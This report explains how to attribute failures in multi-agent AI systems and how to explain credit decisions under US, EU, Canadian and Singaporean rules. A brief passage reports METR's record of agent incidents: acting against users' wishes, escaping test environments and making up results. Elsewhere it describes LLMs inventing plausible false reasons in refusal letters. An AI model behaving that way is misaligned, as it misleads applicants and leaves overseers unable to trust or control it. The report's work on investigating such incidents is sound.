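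The second definition is also hard to apply to agents that sample their words at random. An agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing the problem later, so almost no step before the purchase makes failure inevitable. An investigator would have to use a threshold instead, such as a 95% chance of failure.

Choosing the earliest step is a convention, like the equal split in Shapley's rule. Correcting the date at the start would have prevented the wrong booking, but the search agent could also have prevented it by comparing the flight with the customer's hotel reservation, or the booking agent by asking before paying. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* acknowledges that a run may contain several decisive errors because mistakes spread. The travel company may well prefer to fix the last step, since a confirmation before payment would also catch wrong names and wrong airports.

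A failed run may also have no decisive step. Suppose the planning agent passes on the old date and the booking agent separately picks a flight to the wrong city. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves the customer with a useless ticket, so Δ is zero for every step and the definition attributes the failure to neither agent, although both made mistakes.

*ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers can extend the usual pair of one agent and one step to chains of causes. These answers are closer to what happens in practice, but people have to label more of each run to test them, and will probably agree less often about the labels.

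Small errors add to the difficulty because they compound. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and no later step repairs a mistake, the whole run succeeds only two-thirds of the time:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An engineer could test every agent separately, find each one 98% reliable, and still have a system that fails one customer in three.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

The definitions above all depend on what would have happened after a correction. An engineer who only reads the trace has to guess, but can test the guess by replaying the run. To do this, the engineer restores the state of the system just before the suspect step, replaces the step with a corrected version and lets the agents continue. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines blame in terms of this kind of altered run. It also separates the decisive step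 from the one where the failure becomes visible, which for the Lisbon booking might be when the customer opens her ticket.

One replay isn't enough, because the agents may act differently each time. The booking might have succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed, if the booking agent had happened to ask about the date. The engineer therefore needs repeated runs with and without the correction:

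effect of correcting step t = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t unchanged)

Suppose she tests two repairs and restarts the run 20 times for each version.

| Repair | Successes with it | Successes without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent gets the right date | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 75 points |
| Booking agent asks before paying | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 85 points |

Both repairs clearly work. The difference between 75 and 85 points could easily be chance, so these runs don't show which repair is better. She can choose on other grounds, such as cost and how many other mistakes the confirmation would catch.

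This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion or a correlation between flags and failures, because the engineer changed one thing and measured the result. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend replay as a check on explanations but didn't include it in their own study. They note that Docent, the tool they used for grading, has limited support for such interventions.

The main drawback is the number of runs. Testing every step of a 30-step run with 20 corrected and 20 unchanged continuations requires 1,200 continuations. Each covers about half of the run on average, so the total is equivalent to roughly 600 full runs. The airline runs in the Chaduvula study cost $11.36 for 50 tasks, or about 23 cents each. At that price, investigating one failed booking would cost around $136, and investigating agents that work for hours would cost far more. If a fast method such as StepFinder first narrowed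 the search to three steps, the cost would fall to about $14.

Someone also has to write the 30 corrections. "Use 21 May" corrects only the date. Adding "and be careful because the customer's details may be out of date" also warns the agent about other mistakes, so a success wouldn't show that the wrong date alone caused the failure.

Replays are also difficult because they depend on outside services. The engineer can't buy 40 real tickets, so she needs a copy of the booking system that accepts orders without charging anyone. The flight database's recorded replies cover only 14 May, so she can't reuse them when the corrected run searches for flights on 21 May. She could send the search to the live database, where prices and seats have changed since the original booking, or build a simulated one with invented flights. Replays also require the same models, which a provider may have changed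 or withdrawn by then.

Even a successful replay shows only how the step affected the rest of the run. To find out why the planning agent relied on its notes, she would also have to vary the agent's instructions, the note and the tools available to it.

### Access for outside investigators

The travel company can run these tests because it controls the system. An outsider investigating a serious incident has to ask for access, and the terms of that access determine which of the methods above they can use. If a company shares only transcripts it has picked, the investigator can read what the agents did in those cases but can't estimate how often they behave that way. With the complete transcripts, the investigator could count the cases, but would still need access to the models to test a suspected cause by replay.

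The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving the agents of leading AI companies. Some agents did things their users hadn't wanted, while others escaped from test environments or made up results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which would help them find out which action did the damage and why the agent took it. In a July 2026 post, METR set out the questions these investigations should answer, the access they might require and how to share the findings.

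METR has also published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the incident that prompted the call. The incident was a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR has separately proposed ways to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

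Evaluators cannot always publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than investigating an incident, but its terms show this limit. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that could help other AI developers.

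The transparency approach METR published in October allowed it to disclose whether the company had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The assessment therefore includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see which evidence METR couldn't discuss, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

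## Choosing methods for a system that mixes model types, and what the law requires

Most companies that need to explain an AI system run more than one kind of model, and they often rent some of the parts. They can choose methods by deciding, in order, who is asking, what that person wants to know, what access the company has to the models, how much harm a wrong explanation would do, and how to test the explanation.

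### A selection procedure

The choice of method depends first on who is asking, because one refused loan raises several questions. The applicant wants to know what counted against her. An engineer wants to know whether a software fault contributed, and a bank examiner wants evidence that the model treats applicants sensibly in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a similar list of factors from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which covers what needs explaining, the audience, the importance of the use and the complexity of the model.

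The company should then narrow the request to a specific question whose answer it can check. "Why was I refused?" might mean "Which facts raised my risk most?", which calls for feature attribution, or "What would have got me approved?", which calls for a counterfactual. The applicant may also suspect that the lender has her details wrong, in which case only a record of the inputs will help.

Limited access to a vendor's model rules out some methods. The lender has the most influence over access before it signs the contract, when it can still insist on receiving probabilities, version numbers and notice of changes.

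The harm a wrong explanation could do determines how much evidence the company needs. A misleading heatmap might waste a developer's afternoon, but a false reason in a refusal letter might lead someone to spend her savings paying off a debt that hardly affected the decision, or keep her from disputing the entry that did. If the harm would be serious and no available method passes a suitable test, the company should change the model or have a person make the decision.

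The company should choose the test before it sees the explanations. For a credit model, it could take 500 refused applications, replace the fact named as the main reason with a typical approved applicant's value, and run the model again, then do the same with a fact the explanation ranked low. If the first change lowers the predicted risk more than the second in 480 cases, the ranking is a good guide to what affects the score, but if it does so in only 270, the ranking is little better than chance. Columns that rise and fall together, such as annual income and take-home pay, need to be changed together.

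The table gives a starting point for each class of system.

| Class | Usual methods | Question they answer | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on tabular data | Reading the model itself; SHAP; counterfactuals | Which facts affected this decision, and what would change it? | The answer can depend on the baseline and on correlated columns |
| Deep network for images or text | Heatmaps; covering or altering parts of the input | Which part of the input affected the label? | A convincing heatmap may not reflect the network's calculation |
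| Large language model | Removing passages from the context; logs; probes if the weights are available | Which passage affected this answer? | The model's own account of its reasons may be false |
| Several agents | Linked traces; replay with one step changed | Which step made the task fail? | Replay needs many runs, and several steps may share the blame |

### A lender with four components

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. A deep network reads each applicant's identity document, and boosted trees estimate the applicant's risk. An LLM writes the decision letter, and an orchestrator passes work between the models and sends the letter.

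**The identity document.** The network copies the applicant's name and nine-digit identity number, and the lender uses both to request her credit file. If the network reads each digit correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole number right 99.1% of the time:

0.999⁹ ≈ 0.991

That leaves about 90 wrong numbers in every 10,000 applications. A heatmap would help little here. Instead, the lender can store a cropped picture of each field beside the value the network read, so a clerk can compare the two in seconds. It should also show the values to the applicant and ask her to confirm them. The lender can monitor the network by tracking its confidence and the share of fields that people correct. That share may rise when a government introduces a new document design.

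Before adopting boosted trees for the score, the lender should compare them with a readable model, such as an Explainable Boosting Machine. If it keeps the trees, marginal SHAP suits the refusal letter, because the letter has to report what the model's calculation responded to. The lender also has to choose a baseline for SHAP. The table shows how this choice could affect the SHAP values for an applicant with an estimated risk of 18%, using a model with only three inputs. The values are in percentage points.

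| Input | Compared with all applicants (average risk 12%) | Compared with applicants who barely passed (average risk 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +5 | +3 |
| Debt | +2 | +5 |
| Length of credit history | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +6 | +9 |

The main reason is missed payments in one column and debt in the other, and both columns are correct. People who barely passed tended to have missed some payments but owe little, so this applicant's debt stands out more against theirs. The lender should fix one baseline in advance so that nobody can pick the more convenient reason afterwards.

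It should also avoid turning these values into percentages. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce a suggested sentence for insurance customers that attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. That format doesn't work when some inputs raise the result and others lower it. In the first column above, missed payments would account for 83% of the difference, debt for 33% and credit history for −17%.

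Finally, the lender should store a counterfactual, for example that this applicant would pass if she owed a third less, and check it by running the model again. To monitor the score, the lender can compare predicted with actual defaults and track missed first payments for an earlier warning.

The LLM that writes the refusal letter didn't calculate the score, so it can't explain the refusal by reporting its own reasoning. If the lender gives it the application and asks why the applicant failed, it will probably write something that resembles other refusal letters. "Your income is insufficient" sounds reasonable even if the boosted trees never used income. The applicant can't notice the error, and an employee who reads the letter might not either.

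Even rewording is risky, because an LLM could change "missed payments on your credit file" to "missed payments on your account with us", which would be false if the applicant had never borrowed from this lender. If one letter in 500 contained an invented or altered reason, a lender that refused 20,000 people a year would send 40 such letters.

The lender can prevent this by having ordinary software copy approved sentences for the main reasons into the letter. The LLM writes only the greeting, the next steps and any translation the applicant needs. It should receive the decision and the approved sentences but not the application, so that it has fewer facts from which to make up a reason. Before the letter goes out, a program should check that it contains the approved sentences word for word, and an LLM judge can look for extra reasons in the rest of the text. The lender also needs approved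 sentences in each language it translates letters into. If a check fails, the system should send a standard letter instead.

**The orchestrator.** These steps hardly vary between applicants, so the lender could use a fixed program instead of an agent that decides what to do next, which would leave fewer choices to explain. Either way, the orchestrator should give each application a single identifier that every component passes on, and hold the letter until the checks have passed.

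Each stage needs its own record:

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity document | Image or a reference to it; values read; confidence; corrections; network version |
| Score | All inputs and their sources; model version; estimated risk; threshold; SHAP values and baseline; counterfactual |
| Letter | Approved reasons; prompt and model version; full text sent; results of the checks |
| Orchestrator | Time and order of steps; data passed between them; failures and retries; any human approval |

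These records matter most when every component seems to have worked. Suppose the lender skipped the confirmation step, and the applicant complains that she has never missed a payment. The letter matches the approved reasons, the reasons match the SHAP values, and the SHAP values correctly describe what the boosted trees did. But the trace shows that the credit file is for a number ending in 4471, while the number in the picture of her document ends in 4477. With the right file, the model estimates her risk at 7% and she passes.

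The original explanation accurately described how the model produced the score, but it was wrong about the applicant because the score's records contained another person's missed payments. An investigator with only those records would have found nothing unusual.

### Specific reasons under US law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs this letter for both bank and nonbank lenders. A lender that refuses a consumer must generally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

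Under the regulation's official commentary, as quoted by the consumer data trade association CDIA, lenders must "disclose the actual reasons for denial", even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. So if a lender's model relies on an unexpected fact, the lender can't cite a more familiar one instead. Giving the applicant a plausible reason invented by an LLM would break the same rule.

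The commentary also allows a baseline of applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, or a baseline of all applicants. Both columns in the earlier table could therefore be legitimate, despite their different rankings. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so in a model with many inputs the baseline could determine which facts she is told.

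Two circulars from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. CDIA quotes the bureau as writing that lenders had to give specific reasons even if a black-box model made those reasons hard to identify. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered the checklists in the regulation's sample forms. A lender could rely on a checklist only if its reasons were specific and were the principal ones.

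CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders no longer have the bureau's detailed interpretation of the rules, and the bureau may be less inclined to enforce that interpretation. But the regulation itself imposes the duty that the circulars interpreted, so withdrawing them didn't repeal that duty.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal relies on a credit report. The lender must identify the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. In the mistaken-identity case, this notice might alert her to the wrong file. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so a lender that deletes its traces after 30 days could lose evidence it must keep.

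### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means for credit scoring in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient.

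The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet the standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result.

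That suggestion describes a counterfactual, or something close to one. American law requires the principal reasons, which can draw an applicant's attention to different facts. If the lender uses all applicants as its baseline, its letter lists missed payments first. But the applicant can't undo a missed payment, and she would be approved if her debt were smaller. A lender that operates in both places should store both kinds of explanation.

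An explanation taken from an imitation of the model, the practice that Rudin criticizes, might not satisfy the judgment because of the word "actually". The judgment doesn't name a technique, so a court could accept SHAP values explained in plain language, but the company would need evidence that they reflect the calculation.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. A lender that licenses its score from another company should therefore make sure that the contract allows such disclosure. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the court had ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a scoring company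 can't always avoid these duties by leaving the final refusal to its customer.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The lender's boosted trees are therefore high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that built its own model would be both.

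| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically records events | Provider |
| 13 | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions | Provider |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Provider and deployer |
| 26 | Tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them | Deployer |
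| 86 | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer |

Article 13 covers the information given to the company that uses the system, while Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation. A full technical manual could satisfy much of Article 13 and still be useless to a refused applicant. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial law requires, and other laws may require logs to be kept for longer than six months.

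These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers have since agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The delay covers the chapter containing Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may apply already. However, it depends on a definition of high-risk that is in the delayed chapter. A lender should check the consolidated text before relying on the later date, but it has little to gain from waiting, because data protection law already gives many applicants a right to an explanation.

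### How the supervisors differ

Bank supervisors care more about how a bank builds, checks and controls its models than about a single letter. Their rules differ most in how they treat LLMs and agents.

Three US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their main guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance, often called SR 26-2 after its Federal Reserve number, covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

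The guidance clearly covers the lender's boosted trees and probably covers the document reader, but it doesn't cover the LLM. It excludes the orchestrator if the orchestrator is an agent. It would also exclude a fixed program, because it leaves out rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. A bank could therefore follow the guidance for its score and find nothing in it about the component that writes to customers.

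A bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for systems outside the guidance, according to a sentence from the letter quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. The guidance is not enforceable even for the systems it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. According to KPMG (2026), they will do so if insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. Giving a false reason for refusing credit could be such a violation.

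The agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it as of early December 2026.

Regulators have begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations anyway, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

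The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI, announced a framework for examiners. The OCC (2026) prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person approved it. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it covers credit decisions. Its 16 components include performance monitoring, testing, and documentation that auditors can check.

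The framework suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, their authority and the degree of human oversight, not by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the lender's orchestrator deserves close attention even if it contains no AI, because it can send a refusal without anyone reading it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that the OCC plans to update it regularly.

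Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, uses one guideline for all types of model. *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exception for generative AI or agents. Each institution must keep an inventory of all models whose risk is more than negligible, including those from vendors, and give each one a risk rating. The rating takes into account complexity, autonomy and effects on customers, and determines how much review, documentation and monitoring the model needs.

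Under E-23, the lender would have to consider the document reader and the LLM as well as the score. When justifying a model that uses AI, the lender may need to consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a black box needs other controls. The guideline doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. A bank could rate a drafting tool as negligible and exempt it from most requirements, but an LLM that writes legally required letters would be a poor candidate for this exemption.

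Singapore's rules are also final. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. These include generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The requirements on oversight and risk management apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle from 7 October 2028. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes a draft that included explainability and monitoring among the life-cycle controls, so the later date probably applies to them.

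Singapore also has more practical material. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a handbook on traditional, generative and agentic AI that MAS published with financial institutions in March. In July, MAS and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework that checks and records an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out (Lim, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026). For the lender, this would mean checking a letter's reasons before the orchestrator could send it.

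The agent framework is a non-binding industry white paper, and later versions are planned. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

| Source of guidance | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, SR 26-2 | Conventional models, including AI; excludes generative and agentic AI | Issued; not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | Mainly generative and agentic AI | Issued; sets no expectations for banks |
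| Canada's E-23 | All models, including AI | Final; effective 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore's guidelines | All forms of AI | Final; phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 |
| Singapore's agent framework | AI agents in finance | Industry white paper; further versions planned |

A bank that operates in all three countries would find it simplest to apply the broader Canadian or Singaporean scope everywhere. Otherwise, it would need to decide whether the model in each new product was "generative" before it knew which controls applied.

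### Should high-stakes decisions allow less explainable models?

All of these supervisors leave banks some room to use models they can't fully explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue for allowing this openly, under conditions. They point out that existing rules often require a bank to understand a model's logic and have independent staff check that the model is sound. Applied strictly, these rules could exclude deep networks. Risk ratings add to the problem, because a complex model with an important use gets a high rating, which brings stricter demands for an explanation that the bank can't give.

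A ban could also prevent a bank from using a more accurate model, which could help it avoid bad loans and approve people whom a simpler model would wrongly refuse. The paper therefore proposes, as a first step, that developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by comparing the two in various scenarios. Supervisors could go further and waive part of the explainability standard if the complex model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

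The waiver would apply only to models that fall slightly short of the standard, and supervisors would consider how risky the use is. The bank would have to test frequently whether outputs stay consistent, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor the model in use. It might also need stronger data controls and more human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the model in extreme conditions, and for important uses the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly.

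The paper is more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. It suggests allowing complex models only for some types of risk or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement. Under the current Basel III floor of 72.5%, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method must report at least $72.5 billion, even if its own models produce a lower figure. A higher floor would limit the damage if a complex model underestimated risk.

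In April 2026, the OCC withdrew its 2021 handbook, which was part of the US guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. In it, the agency had told examiners to consider whether a model's explainability suited its use. The argument for a waiver is therefore more relevant to supervisors that still set such standards than to current US guidance.

Rudin argues instead that high-stakes uses should be restricted to simple models, because a person can check the model's own calculation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also report positions more cautious than their own. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

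The safeguards don't do much to solve the problem of the refusal letter, because neither monitoring nor a circuit breaker explains why a particular applicant was refused. Human oversight may not help much either. In the experiment with hospital clinicians described earlier, heatmaps that revealed a model's bias did little to protect the clinicians using it.

The lender can estimate the trade-off between fewer defaults and accurate explanations. Suppose its boosted trees and a readable additive model would each approve 10,000 loans a year, and 480 of the trees' borrowers would default compared with 500 of the additive model's. A difference of 20 could easily be chance. Suppose also that, in tests, SHAP gives the wrong main reason for 3% of the 20,000 refusals, so 600 people a year would receive misleading letters. The trees would be far from "unambiguously and significantly better", and the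 lender should use the additive model. If the trees had only 300 defaults, the case for them would be much stronger, but the lender would still owe those 600 people their actual reasons.

The case for a waiver is strongest where no simple model can do the job. A short decision tree can't read a photographed identity document, and a clerk who typed in the number would make mistakes too. The lender can also check the network's output against the picture without understanding the network. It can't check a credit refusal this way because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it has more reason to insist on a calculation that people can read.
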